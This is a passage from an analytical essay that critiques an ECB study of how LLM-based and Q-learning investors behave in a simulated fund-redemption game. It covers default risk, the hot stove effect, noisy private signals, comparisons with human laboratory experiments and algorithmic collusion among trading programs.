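The split appeared with all three prompts, so it doesn't depend on one wording. But the neutral prompt, which left out the financial setting, reduced redemptions even though the payoffs were the same. More of the reasoning texts under that prompt included a prediction that everyone would choose the action that stood for staying.

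Anand and colleagues suggest that this comes from caution the model acquired in training. Developers often train LLMs on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anand and colleagues cite Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) for evidence that this makes LLMs more risk-averse. Mentioning money might trigger this caution and make the certain payoff from redeeming more attractive.

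Their own results make this hard to accept. If the financial setting made the model dislike risk, a chance of losing everything should have led to many more redemptions, but the LLM investors behaved almost the same when the fund could default. In slides from December 2025, Anand and colleagues report that they looked for risk aversion in the reasoning texts from that experiment and found it played no role. Risk aversion could still have affected decisions without appearing in the text, but then the text would be a poor guide to why the model made them.

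The financial wording may instead change the model's predictions about other investors. People often write about mass redemptions because something has gone wrong, so a prompt about redeeming fund shares could make a run seem more likely. This would fit the more optimistic beliefs under the neutral prompt. The model may also choose one letter more often whatever it stands for, which could be tested by swapping the labels.

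### Recall or reasoning

Anand and colleagues argue that the LLM investors would all have given the same answer if they had simply retrieved a known solution from their training data. They conclude from the disagreement that these investors are behaving strategically and are not "stochastic parrots". Emily Bender and colleagues popularised that phrase in 2021 for language models that reproduce patterns in text without understanding them.

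The argument works only if the training data contain a single solution, but textbooks offer several for this kind of game. They explain that both equilibria are possible, that one is better for everyone, that risk dominance may select the other, and that a cautious player can choose the option with the best guaranteed payoff. A model that recalled a different passage each time would also produce disagreement. The four beliefs at θ = 0.55 look a lot like these ideas, although the list given to the sorting model may have strengthened the resemblance.

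The calculations are better evidence against simple recall. The LLM investors found the right break-even number for each value of the fundamentals in a game with 50 investors, 30 of them active, and an illiquidity of 0.25. A textbook is unlikely to contain those exact answers. The results from the narrative prompt are also evidence against recall, since investors who had to work out the payoffs from a story behaved much like those who had the formula.

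This suggests that the model can calculate payoffs in an unfamiliar case, but it doesn't show how the model forms its expectations about other investors, the source of the disagreement. The model could calculate correctly and still take those expectations from standard treatments of bank runs and coordination games. None of the three prompts removes both the formula and the fund, because the neutral one keeps the formula and the narrative one keeps the fund. A story with the same payoffs but no fund, no formula and no resemblance to a bank run would be a stronger test.

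## Second experiment: the fund may default

In the second experiment, an investor who stays receives the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff is the same as in the first experiment, so theory predicts that investors will behave exactly as before.

The LLM investors more or less did, but the Q-learning investors didn't. Without default risk, they had switched from all redeeming to all staying at about 0.56. With it, Anand and colleagues found that they switched at about 0.85.

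### Runs on funds that should have been safe

The no-redemption bound is about 0.77. Between that value and 0.85, the Q-learning investors redeemed even though staying in the fund would have paid more on average, whatever the other investors did.

When θ = 0.80 and everyone stays, each investor earns 1.60 on average. If all 30 active investors redeem, each of them gets 1, and the forced sales cut the average payoff of the 20 passive investors to 1.00, so the total payoff falls from 80 to 50. But an investor who stayed while the other 29 active investors redeemed would still earn 1.05 on average, slightly more than the 1 from redeeming.

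The ECB bulletin calls mass redemption a "lose-lose" equilibrium and contrasts it with pricing algorithms that have learned to collude for their own benefit. That description fits fundamentals between 0.50 and 0.77. Above 0.77, mass redemption isn't an equilibrium, because any one investor could gain on average by staying. This is worse than the classic bank panic, in which each depositor is right to leave once the others are leaving.

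The figure of 0.85 describes the investors at the end of training, when some were still changing their behaviour. At most values of θ, the share who redeemed had converged to 100 percent, but at some intermediate values it was still drifting upwards and differed widely between the 25 training rounds. An average of 50 percent at such a value could mean either that half the investors redeemed in each round or that all of them redeemed in half of the rounds. Anand and colleagues conclude that "all stay" is truly stable only at θ = 1, where the fund cannot default.

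### The hot stove effect

Anand and colleagues attribute the result to the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on one again, or on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) introduced the idea in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, proposing that the way people and organisations learn could also explain why they seem to avoid risk and resist change. Observers usually attribute this to character or culture.

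A Q-learning investor's Q-value for staying is an estimate that rises and falls with luck. If it is too high, the investor keeps staying, and the payoffs soon bring it back down. If it falls below 1, the investor starts to redeem. While redeeming, the investor doesn't learn what staying would have paid, so the estimate stays too low until the investor happens to try staying again, which may take a long time or never happen.

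*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives a small example that needs no algorithm. A learner tries something whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. After two tries, the learner takes ten more if the average so far is positive and only one more if it is negative. Across many such learners, the mean final average is −0.14, and about 59 percent finish with an average below zero. They all calculate their averages correctly, but a bad start counts for more in the final average because fewer later results dilute it.

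Two of Denrell's other results are relevant to the fund. The bias grows with the spread of the payoffs, so in the example a standard deviation of 5 makes it five times as large. The bias also appears when the learner gives a fixed weight to the newest payoff, as the ECB's investors do.

The effect arises because the investor stops learning about staying once the Q-value of staying drops below 1, and default risk makes that Q-value swing widely enough to fall that low. The non-technical summary of the working paper attributes the effect to rare bad outcomes that weigh heavily on later decisions. This could mislead, since the update rule treats a payoff of zero like any other. At θ = 0.80, with everyone staying and a Q-value of 1.60, a default lowers the Q-value by 0.16 and a success raises it by 0.04. There are four successes for every default on average, so the two cancel out.

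It is less clear whether people learn this way. Denrell points to good experimental support for the effect in individuals. But in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert ran two experiments in which people chose repeatedly between options whose payoffs changed over time, and the typical participant did not learn to become risk-averse. So the result for Q-learning investors is weak evidence about how human investors would react to defaults.

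### A streak of defaults at θ = 0.80

The following illustration uses the study's settings, but it is not one of its experiments. Suppose all thirty active investors are staying, and one of them has the correct Q-values, 1.60 for staying and 1 for redeeming. Then the fund defaults several times in a row. (Each default happens in a different episode at this θ, and each episode starts with a full fund.) Every default multiplies the Q-value of staying by 0.9:

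| Defaults in a row | Q-value of staying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.94 |

After the fifth default, redeeming looks better. The chance that the next five episodes at this θ all end in default is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. But an investor encounters each value of θ about 20,000 times during training, so such a streak will almost certainly happen. Five defaults with a success or two in between can also be enough if the Q-value was already a little low.

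In Anand and colleagues' description of the game, the fund itself defaults, so a default simultaneously hits everyone who stayed. All thirty investors record the same zeros in the same episodes, and their Q-values for staying should drop below 1 at nearly the same moment. Some of what looks like coordination may therefore just be thirty copies of one algorithm reacting to the same defaults. Drawing success or failure independently for each investor could separate this effect from coordination, and would leave every average unchanged.

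Once investors have switched to redeeming, they get few chances to discover the mistake. By the end of training, they choose at random only about 0.7 percent of the time, and only half of those choices are to stay. Over the last 100,000 episodes, an investor who redeems at θ = 0.80 will try staying there only about 23 times.

Those tries also pay less than before, because the other investors are now redeeming. A success pays 1.31 instead of 2, and the average payoff is about 1.05. One success raises the Q-value from 0.94 to 0.98, and a second raises it to 1.01. The investor then returns to staying, but a default in the next episode would lower the Q-value to 0.91.

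If nobody else could leave the fund, an investor would recover much faster, because a single success would pay the full 2 and raise the Q-value from 0.94 to 1.05. So in this illustration the hot stove effect starts the run, and the harm that redemptions do to the investors who stay keeps it going. Anand and colleagues report how a single investor behaves only for the case without default risk, so we can't tell from their results how much each effect contributes.

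### Why the switch came near 0.85

In a sounder fund, the Q-value starts higher and defaults are rarer. At θ = 0.90, it takes six defaults in a row to push the Q-value from its correct level to below 1, and the chance of that is 1 in a million. At 0.95, it takes seven, and the chance is about 1 in 1.3 billion.

Less perfect streaks can do the same damage, so the real chances are higher. A rough calculation from the update rule, with everyone staying at first, gives the typical wait before the Q-value drops below 1:

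| Fundamentals (θ) | Typical wait, in episodes at that θ | Likely within about 20,000 episodes? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,000 | Almost certain |
| 0.85 | 7,000 | Likely |
| 0.90 | More than 100,000 | Unlikely |

The change from likely to unlikely falls close to where the Q-learning investors switched. This supports the hot stove explanation, but it also means that the switch point of 0.85 depends partly on how long the training lasted. With ten times as many episodes, the switch should move closer to 1.

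It also explains why only θ = 1 looks stable in the long run. At any lower value, a bad enough streak will come eventually, and by then investors will have stopped exploring. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves, for firms that set prices by Q-learning, that experimentation stops for good at some point if the chances of a random choice add up to a finite total over all future rounds. In the ECB study, the total is about 100,000 random choices per investor, and fewer than 700 of them would come after episode 500,000, even if training continued forever.

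For very sound funds, though, a run would take extremely long to emerge. At θ = 0.95, it would take many millions of episodes at that value alone. In principle, the algorithm eventually produces a run on every fund with any default risk, but no real investor will make the same decision that many times.

### Making defaults less costly

If wide swings in the payoff cause the problem, then narrower swings with the same average should reduce it. Anand and colleagues tested this by letting stayers recover an amount Y when the fund defaults, and lowering the payoff from success to compensate:

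success pays R − Y × (1 − θ) / θ, and default pays Y

If nobody redeems, then at θ = 0.80 and Y = 0.75 a success pays 1.81 and a default pays 0.75. The average is still 1.60.

As Y rose from 0 to 0.75, the fundamental at which investors switched from redeeming to staying fell by about 0.20, to roughly 0.65. This is below the no-redemption bound, so investors no longer redeemed when staying was best whatever the others did. They still redeemed at higher fundamentals than in the first experiment, where they switched at about 0.56.

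With Y = 0.75 and θ = 0.80, each default moves the Q-value a tenth of the way towards 0.75 instead of towards zero. It would take twelve defaults in a row to push it below 1, and the chance of that is about 1 in 244 million.

This is the most convincing follow-up test because it changes only the spread of payoffs and keeps the average the same. An investor who had correctly learned the averages would have ignored the change. Anand and colleagues add that, as long as Y is below 1, full redemption still seems to be the only stable outcome in the very long run, since a default then pays less than redeeming.

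### Slower learning

The learning rate α should matter too, because it sets how far a single default moves the Q-value. Anand and colleagues compared several learning rates at θ = 0.80. At every rate, the investors first learned to stay. Those with high rates later drifted back to redeeming, and the higher the rate, the sooner this happened. The slowest learners were still staying when training ended.

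The same illustration as before, with everyone staying at θ = 0.80, shows why the learning rate makes such a difference. The rates in this table are examples:

| Learning rate (α) | Defaults in a row needed | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 | 1 in 125 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 1 in 9.8 million |

Anand and colleagues conclude that slower learning only postpones an instability inherent in reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. That seems too strong. Halving the learning rate from 0.10 to 0.05 makes the necessary streak about 3,000 times rarer, and a delay that long can solve the problem in practice. The instability also depends on a learning rate that never shrinks, which reinforcement learning doesn't require.

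### When redeemers can also go unpaid

So far, redeeming has always paid 1, and the investors may have been drawn to it as the only certain payoff. To test this, Anand and colleagues made redeeming risky as well by removing the passive investors, so that everybody could redeem. At the baseline illiquidity, the fund can then pay only the first 80 percent of investors in full, and the rest get nothing.

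The possibility of default made the runs worse. The point at which agents switched to staying rose from about 0.85 to about 0.95. Anand and colleagues explain that a mass redemption hurts stayers more than redeemers. If everyone else redeems, a lone stayer will get nothing, while a redeemer has about an 80 percent chance of being paid.

But the test doesn't fully answer the concern behind it. Redeeming is risky only when more than 80 percent of investors do it. As long as most investors stay, redeeming still pays a certain 1, so a streak of defaults can start the drift away from staying just as before. A better test would always add some random variation to the payoff from redeeming and keep its average at 1.

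The runs at 0.95 also differ from those in the main experiment because redeeming was not a mistake once the others were redeeming. Without passive investors, the fund no longer has a no-redemption bound. Even at θ = 1, an investor who expects all the others to redeem should redeem too, because the fund will have nothing left. "All redeem" is therefore an equilibrium at every value of θ, though the Q-learning investors still ended up in the worse of two equilibria.

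### Was Q-learning set up to fail?

The ECB study breaks three of the conditions under which Q-learning is guaranteed to find the correct values. A critic could therefore say that the runs come from misusing the algorithm and are weak evidence about AI investors. The strength of this objection depends on what each condition does.

**The learning rate.** The theorem of Watkins and Dayan requires the learning rates for each choice in each state to add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. The first condition lets the program recover from any bad start, and the second makes the effect of luck die out. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meets both conditions and makes the Q-value the plain average of all payoffs so far. After 1,000 tries at θ = 0.80, five defaults in a row would lower it only from 1.60 to 1.59.

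A fixed rate of 0.1 fails the second part, since adding 0.01 forever gives an infinite total. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) shows that with a fixed rate the Q-values never settle on a single number, because their variance doesn't shrink to zero. For an investor at θ = 0.80 with everyone staying, the Q-value keeps fluctuating around 1.60 with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Meeting the second part would have made streaks of defaults harmless.

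Exploration may fade, but not so fast that the program eventually stops trying one of its choices. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) shows that choosing at random with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1, meets this condition. These probabilities add up to infinity, unlike those in the ECB study.

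Breaking this condition matters less than it seems, because the theorem guarantees correct values only after an infinite amount of training. Over 500,000 episodes, a schedule that satisfies the condition could do worse than the ECB's. Over 20,000 visits to a state, the schedule of Singh and colleagues would produce fewer than 11 random choices on average, compared with about 4,000 by the ECB's investors.

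The average payoff from staying changes as the other investors learn. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the field, explains that this invalidates the convergence proofs for single learners. Programs that ignore the other learners may never converge, although they can still do well in practice. No learning rate or exploration schedule would fix this, and a newer algorithm might not either, since *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports no general guarantee for any reinforcement learner in its pricing game.

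The first experiment shows that broken conditions alone don't produce these runs. Its investors used the same fixed learning rate, explored on the same schedule and learned alongside the same number of others, but they still chose correctly wherever there was a single right answer. They ran on funds above the no-redemption bound only after default risk was added. Default risk wasn't enough by itself either, since the slowest learners still stayed at θ = 0.80. The runs came from risky payoffs combined with fast learning and too little exploration.

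A more careful design may not remove the bias, because some caution can emerge even without a fixed learning rate. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied a program that keeps plain averages of past payoffs and slowly reduces its exploration. It chose between a certain payoff of 0 and a gamble that paid 1 or −1 with equal chances. Both options average 0, yet the probability that the program picks the certain payoff approaches 100 percent over time.

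But if the gamble is better on average, the program eventually learns to take it, although this took a long time in their simulations. At θ = 0.80, staying beats redeeming by a wide margin as long as the others stay. A lone investor designed this way should therefore recover from an early streak of defaults, but the proof doesn't apply to thirty investors who learn together.

Haupt and Narayanan also describe two ways to correct the bias. A program can give more weight to payoffs from choices it was unlikely to make, or it can add a bonus to the estimated value of choices it has rarely tried. The bonus seems well suited to the fund, since it would lead investors to try staying again after a long run of redeeming. Nobody has yet reported trying it in the redemption game.

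### Is exploration too expensive?

Anand and colleagues accept that the result depends on limited exploration. If investors kept exploring at a constant rate, they would still sometimes stay in the fund after a bad streak, and their Q-values would better reflect the true averages. But they consider constant exploration unrealistic because of the cost of training.

This is a reasonable defence for an algorithm that learns with real money. A random redemption at θ = 0.80, when everyone else stays, gives up 0.60 on average. But a firm could train its algorithm in a simulation, as the ECB study did, where a bad choice wastes only computing time. The firm would instead need to know whether the simulated defaults resemble real ones.

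Investors can also learn what staying earns without exploring. Funds publish their returns, so an investor who redeemed can look up how those who stayed have done. The Q-learning investors lack this information, and the hot stove effect depends on their not having it. An algorithm that updated the Q-value of staying from published returns would usually correct itself after a bad streak. It would have more trouble after a full run, because the forced sales would have reduced the returns it observed. At θ = 0.80, the passive investors who stay through a full run earn 1.00 on average, the same as those who redeem.

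The defence doesn't cover the learning rate either, because a lower rate doesn't make each trial more expensive. A firm might still keep the rate fixed because markets change, and an algorithm that averages over its whole history adapts slowly. The firm would then be accepting some overreaction to recent losses in exchange for faster adjustment. Finding out how many firms use settings like those in the study would tell us more than any theorem about how worrying the result is.

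### LLM investors who know the odds

For the LLM investors, Anand and colleagues changed one line of the prompt so that staying would pay the usual amount with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The share of investors who redeemed was almost the same as in the first experiment. The investors all stayed in sound funds and were still divided over funds between the two bounds.

The reasoning texts suggest why. Anand and colleagues extracted from them the number of other investors who would have to redeem before staying and redeeming paid the same on average. The investors got this number almost exactly right:

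| Fundamentals (θ) | Average break-even number in the texts | Correct number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 13.56 | 13.33 |
| 0.60 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 0.65 | 24.00 | 24.00 |
| 0.70 | 26.67 | 26.67 |
| 0.75 | 28.57 | 28.57 |

The small error at 0.55 seems to come from a single text. The reported average and variance are exactly those that would result if 29 of the 30 investors gave the correct number and one gave 20.

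The number of investors who expected everyone to stay also barely changed, as did the numbers who expected everyone to leave or had no expectation. Anand and colleagues conclude that the LLM investors weighted each payoff by its probability and then treated the average as if it were guaranteed.

The ECB bulletin's simpler explanation is that the LLM investors don't learn from past payoffs. An investor who plays only once has no earlier defaults to overreact to, which rules out the hot stove effect. But this explanation is incomplete, because someone who plays once can still dislike a gamble. The prompt may have discouraged such risk aversion by telling the model to maximise its return, which it apparently interpreted as the average return.

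Ignoring risk helps keep the fund stable, but it may not be what a client wants. At θ = 0.80, an LLM investor stays in a fund that has a one in five chance of losing everything. That is a sensible choice for someone with many small investments, but a poor one for someone whose savings are all in this fund. The experiment doesn't show what the model would do if its prompt described such a client.

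The LLM investors also knew the probability of default, while the Q-learning investors had to learn it from their payoffs. A simple program that knew the odds could also have calculated the average payoff and ignored the risk.

People often choose differently when they know the odds than when they learn from experience, and researchers have started to look for a similar gap in language models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares how 20 LLMs handle risky choices when they read the odds and when they read a history of outcomes. A similar test in the redemption game would replace θ in the prompt with a list of past payoffs from staying. If the list ended with several defaults, the answers would show whether a run of bad outcomes can lead an LLM investor to redeem too.

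## Third experiment: each investor sees a different signal

In the first two experiments, every investor knew the fundamentals exactly. In the third, Anand and colleagues hid them and gave each investor a private signal. The signal was within 0.01 of the true value in one version and within 0.05 in the other.

The prompt explained to the LLM investors that the fundamentals could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, how large the errors in their signals could be, and that each investor's error was independent of the others'. The Q-learning investors received no explanation. Their signal determined which row of the table they used, while their payoff from staying depended on the true fundamentals.

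In theory, investors should redeem if their signal is below about 0.572. The share who redeem then depends on how many signals fall below that cutoff:

| True fundamentals (θ) | Should redeem, errors up to 0.01 | Should redeem, errors up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 100% | 97% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 72% |
| 0.575 | 34% | 47% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 22% |
| 0.625 | 0% | 0% |

### The LLM investors agree on a rule

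The LLM investors' redemptions followed the theory closely at both noise levels, dropping sharply near the cutoff when signal errors were small and falling gradually when they were larger.

The sharp drop in redemptions is the better evidence that investors had started to use the same rule. A gradual fall alone would not show this, because disagreement also produced a gradual fall in the first experiment.

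The reasoning texts are consistent with this. Anand and colleagues analysed the thirty texts from one round at θ = 0.55 with signal errors of up to 0.05. In the first experiment, investors at this value held four kinds of belief about the others. In all thirty texts from this round, the investor expected the others to redeem if their signals were below some threshold, a belief that was not on the sorting model's list.

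Sixteen of the thirty investors redeemed and fourteen stayed. Anand and colleagues attribute this entirely to the investors' different signals. The theory predicts 21 or 22 redemptions on average, and chance alone would produce a number as low as 16 only a few times in a hundred. The investors may therefore have used a slightly lower cutoff, around 0.55, or some may have miscalculated. Comparing each investor's signal with its decision would help distinguish these explanations, because under a shared cutoff everyone who redeemed must have had a lower signal than everyone who stayed.

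The ECB bulletin's statement that private signals lead the LLM investors to take the same action holds when fundamentals are well away from the cutoff. At 0.55, the investors followed the same rule but took different actions. With 16 redemptions, those who stayed received 0.97, when everyone could have received 1.10. The signals helped more at fundamentals between about 0.62 and 0.77, where theory predicts no redemptions once signals are private. The LLM investors had been divided over such funds in the first experiment.

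### Why less information led to more agreement

In the first experiment, nothing in the prompt helped an investor predict the others' choices. A private signal does help, because it indicates what the others have seen. With errors of up to 0.05, an investor with a signal of 0.60 knows that the true value is between 0.55 and 0.65, and that every other signal is between 0.50 and 0.70. The investor can naturally assume that those with low signals will redeem, and then only has to find the signal at which redeeming and staying pay the same. There is only one such signal.

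But the noise alone can't explain the change in behavior. An investor whose signal is off by at most 0.01 knows almost as much about the fund as one who sees the exact value, yet the LLM investors went from a wide split in their decisions to a sharp switch between staying and redeeming. The theory has a similarly abrupt change, from two equilibria to one.

The prompt changed much more than the investors' knowledge of the fund did. It now described how the signals worked, which may have been enough to suggest a threshold. Anand and colleagues seem to suspect this too. They propose repeating the experiment with the narrative prompt, which has no formulas, and expect more disagreement if investors aren't told how the signals work.

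### Reasoning or recognition

The new part of the prompt reads much like an economics paper on global games. It uses a Greek letter for the error and states that errors are uniform and independent. Some of the LLM investors mentioned global games by name, while others wrote about a symmetric threshold equilibrium or went straight to the calculation. Anand and colleagues regard these as different terms for the same reasoning.

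The ECB study treats the disagreement in the first experiment as evidence against simple recall. By that test, the third experiment looks like recall, because all thirty investors expressed the same belief, and it is the standard one for this kind of problem.

The calculations are again the best evidence that the model did more than recall a textbook answer, since a textbook is unlikely to give the cutoff for this particular fund. The LLM investors also stayed close to the theory when Anand and colleagues changed the fund's illiquidity, and with it the cutoff. The model most likely recognised the type of problem and then worked out the answer, as an economics student would in an exam.

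If so, the result may not carry over to real funds, where investors aren't told how wrong everyone's information might be. A better test would give each LLM investor a slightly different analyst's report on the fund, without mentioning errors or their distribution. If the investors still switched at about the same point, that would show that private information itself produces the agreement. If they split again, the wording of the prompt probably produced the agreement in the original experiment.

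### Noisy signals make Q-learning investors redeem more

With errors of up to 0.01, the Q-learning investors also behaved much as the theory predicts. But this version hardly tests them, because each signal practically reveals the true value. The fundamentals in the study are 0.025 apart, so errors this small can't make one value look like the next.

When the signals had errors of up to 0.05, more Q-learning investors redeemed than the theory predicts. Anand and colleagues explain that different signals lead to different choices, and that the investors who redeem reduce the payoff of those who stay. This lowers the Q-value of staying, so more investors redeem. In their June 2025 draft, they add that the programs can't distinguish a low payoff caused by weak fundamentals from one caused by other investors leaving.

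This explains why some investors redeem, but not why they redeem more than in theory, since the theoretical cutoff already allows for the harm done by others' redemptions. Part of the answer may be a mild form of the hot stove effect. Suppose an investor with a signal of 0.575 stays while the others follow the theoretical cutoff. The payoff is about 0.71 if the true value is 0.525, and 1.25 if it is 0.625. On average staying pays slightly more than redeeming, but a few low payoffs in a row can push the Q-value of staying below 1. The payoffs vary much less than under default risk, where a stayer gets either nothing or up to 2, so the bias should be smaller, as it was in the experiment.

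The behaviour was also more stable than under default risk. At intermediate fundamentals, the share who redeemed levelled off, with some investors leaving and others staying. Anand and colleagues conclude that these partial redemptions are a real equilibrium, as the theory predicts. The fading of exploration does not by itself explain why behaviour settled, because exploration faded in the same way under default risk, where redemptions kept rising.

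### Do Q-learning investors respond to signals?

The two ECB publications disagree about how Q-learning investors respond to private signals. The bulletin calls them "unresponsive" because their behaviour is shaped by trial and error rather than by the accuracy of their information. The working paper describes them as more sensitive than LLM investors to the precision of signals, and says that even small differences in information prevent them from herding.

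The working paper bases its statement on the version with noisy signals and no default risk, where the Q-learning investors stopped acting as a group near the cutoff. The bulletin bases its statement on a chart whose note omits how noisy the signals were and whether the fund could default. The bulletin's main chart shows Q-learning investors leaving strong funds, which suggests it includes default risk, and the chart on signals may include it too. The working paper reports that, with default risk and precise signals, Q-learning investors redeem at almost all fundamentals, so "unresponsive" fairly describes that case.

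In the June 2025 draft, noisier signals increased redemptions both with and without default risk, so the description is not fair when signals are noisy.

The claim about herding also needs a qualification. Noisy signals make a complete run less likely near the cutoff, but they also cause redemptions from funds that nobody would otherwise have left. At θ = 0.60, all the Q-learning investors stayed in the first experiment. With signal errors of up to 0.05, about a fifth should redeem even in theory, and the Q-learning investors tended to redeem more than that.

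### Fragility and illiquidity

Anand and colleagues define fragility as the average share of investors who redeem across twenty tested values of θ above 0.50. The Q-learning investors ran at two of these values in the first experiment, so fragility was 10 percent. With default risk, it was roughly two-thirds.

They then varied the fund's illiquidity from 0.05 to 0.35. With errors of up to 0.05, the theoretical cutoffs imply that fragility on these twenty values should rise from about 3 percent to 19 percent. The results depended on the type of investor:

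| Investors | Can the fund default? | Errors up to 0.01 | Errors up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | No | Close to theory, rises with illiquidity | Close to theory, rises with illiquidity |
| Q-learning | No | Close to theory, rises with illiquidity | Above theory, rises with illiquidity |
| Q-learning | Yes | Far above theory, barely changes | Far above theory, rises with illiquidity |

Anand and colleagues did not test LLM investors with default risk in this experiment because default risk had made no difference to those investors in the second. They haven't reported whether that still holds when signals are private.

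Illiquidity barely matters in one case because the Q-learning investors already redeem from almost every fund, so fragility has little room to rise. The hot stove effect can also start without illiquidity. Investors who stay receive nothing in a default, however easily the fund can sell its assets, so as long as everyone stays, the same streak of defaults makes redeeming look better at any λ. When signals are noisy, more investors stay at intermediate fundamentals, and their payoffs still depend on how much each redemption costs the fund.

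The upward slope in that last case is less certain than the rest. In the June 2025 draft, fragility under default risk hardly changed with illiquidity at either noise level. The Q-learning investors in the draft explored less, with about 71,000 random choices each instead of 100,000, and trained on a different set of fundamentals, so the slope may depend on the details of training. Default risk also did more damage than noise in the draft, where fragility was higher when investors knew the fundamentals exactly and the fund could default than when signals were noisy and it could not.

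### How people play this kind of game

None of these results shows how people would behave. The closest comparison is a laboratory experiment based on speculative attacks on a currency, which Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels report in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Their earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), gives the details.

Students in Frankfurt and Barcelona played in groups of fifteen. Each chose between a safe option, which paid 20 or 50 points, and a risky one, which paid Y points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. Y ranged from 10 to 90, and the higher it was, the fewer players had to choose the risky option for it to pay. The safe option resembles redeeming and the risky one resembles staying, although the instructions called them only A and B. Thirteen groups knew Y exactly. In the other twelve, each player saw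 a private signal within 10 points of Y. Everyone made 160 decisions and learned the results after every ten.

The table gives the average point at which players switched to the risky option in the last four rounds at each safe payoff. It covers the version most groups played. A lower number means players were more willing to rely on each other.

| Safe payoff | Theory, private signals | People, private signals | People, Y known |
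|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 66 | 57 | 53 |

With private signals, people matched the theory almost exactly when the safe option paid 20, but were much more willing to take the risk than it predicted when the safe option paid 50. About 92 percent of first-time players' strategies were consistent with a sensible threshold, so the LLM investors' assumption that others use one would also be reasonable if the others were people.

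When players knew Y, two outcomes were possible in theory over a wide range, as in the first ECB experiment. People still settled on a common switching point, and in 24 of 26 cases a single value of Y separated failed attempts from successful ones. Private signals made switching points more varied among people but less varied among the LLM investors. Heinemann and colleagues also found no sign of the sudden change in behaviour that the theory predicts when exact information becomes slightly noisy, and they suspect that behaviour changes gradually.

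The students had a lot of practice, though, while each LLM investor played only once. In the first round, on average about 11 of 15 inexperienced players behaved as if they had a sensible threshold, and by the second round almost 13 did. The LLM investors might also have disagreed less if they had seen some results.

People were also more optimistic about each other than the Q-learning investors appeared to be. When they knew Y, their choices were consistent with believing that each other player had a two in three chance of taking the risky option, although Heinemann and colleagues chose that figure after seeing the data. In the redemption game, the same belief would make an investor switch at about 0.53, compared with about 0.56 for the Q-learning investors in the first experiment. If people were as optimistic with their savings as the students were with €14 to €22, they might run on slightly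 fewer funds than the Q-learning investors did or the theory predicts.

Szkup and Trevino (2015) found in *Costly information acquisition in a speculative attack* that as private signals became more precise, participants moved towards the outcome that was best for everyone, not towards the risk-dominant one that the theory predicts. The LLM investors with precise signals switched where the theory predicts, so in this respect they followed the theory more closely than people did.

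*AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) directly compares Q-learning traders with people in a game where traders decide whether to attack a currency. Attacking is the risky choice that pays only if enough others join in, so it corresponds to staying in the fund. With imprecise signals, the Q-learning traders attacked less readily than theory predicts, which fits the excess redemptions in the ECB study. But they attacked more readily than people in laboratory experiments, who became very cautious when their information was poor. The students in Frankfurt and Barcelona weren't that cautious, so the comparison may depend on how poor the signals are. Still, a Q-learning investor that redeems more often than theory predicts may redeem less often than a person with the same information.

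## Learning algorithms in other market experiments

Economists who put learning programs into simulated markets had mostly worried that the programs would earn too much. The current wave of this research started with Calvano and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They let Q-learning programs set prices in a simple market with a few competing sellers, and the programs reliably learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

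The fund investors used the same learning method and ended up worse off. Later experiments with simulated traders help to explain why.

### Traders who hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a market in which two Q-learning programs trade on inside knowledge. In each period, both programs learn what an asset is worth and choose how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders. Another group of investors ignores news about the asset and buys less when the price is higher. A market maker, a dealer who trades with everyone, sees the total of the programs' and noise traders' orders and sets the price. The asset then pays out, and a new one replaces it.

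The two programs face a dilemma, because their own orders move the price against them. Suppose an asset is worth 12 more than its usual price, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1 (these numbers are made up, but the formulas are those of the study):

| Units bought by A and B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 and 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 4.5 and 3 | 20.25 | 13.50 |

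Two traders who maximise their own profits end up buying 4 units each. As a cartel they would buy 3 each, but either could then gain by secretly buying more.

When there was little noise, the programs' profits rose about 75 percent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. They earned roughly 10 percent more than they would have under competition, almost all of it at the expense of the investors who ignored news. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and continued each session until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

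The programs' profits were high when there was very little noise or a lot of it, and lower in between. Dou and colleagues found that the programs reached these high profits in two ways.

### Profits from punishment

When there was little noise, the last price showed how aggressively both programs had traded. Each program observed that price and the asset's past value, so it could learn to trade differently after a large price movement than after a small one.

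Early in training, when the other program often chose at random, large orders earned the most. Both programs then started to place large orders regularly, which reduced their profits and gradually lowered the Q-values of large orders. Exploration showed that small orders earned more after a period in which the price had moved only moderately. Small orders kept the next price movement moderate, so the programs kept placing them. After a big price movement, large orders still had the highest Q-values.

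The extra profit depended on something like a threat of retaliation. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more for a single period, it gained and the other lost. In the next period both traded aggressively and both lost money. The programs did not react to a sudden random order worth 0.25 percent of a program's usual trade, but they did react to one of 2.5 percent or more. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit vanished.

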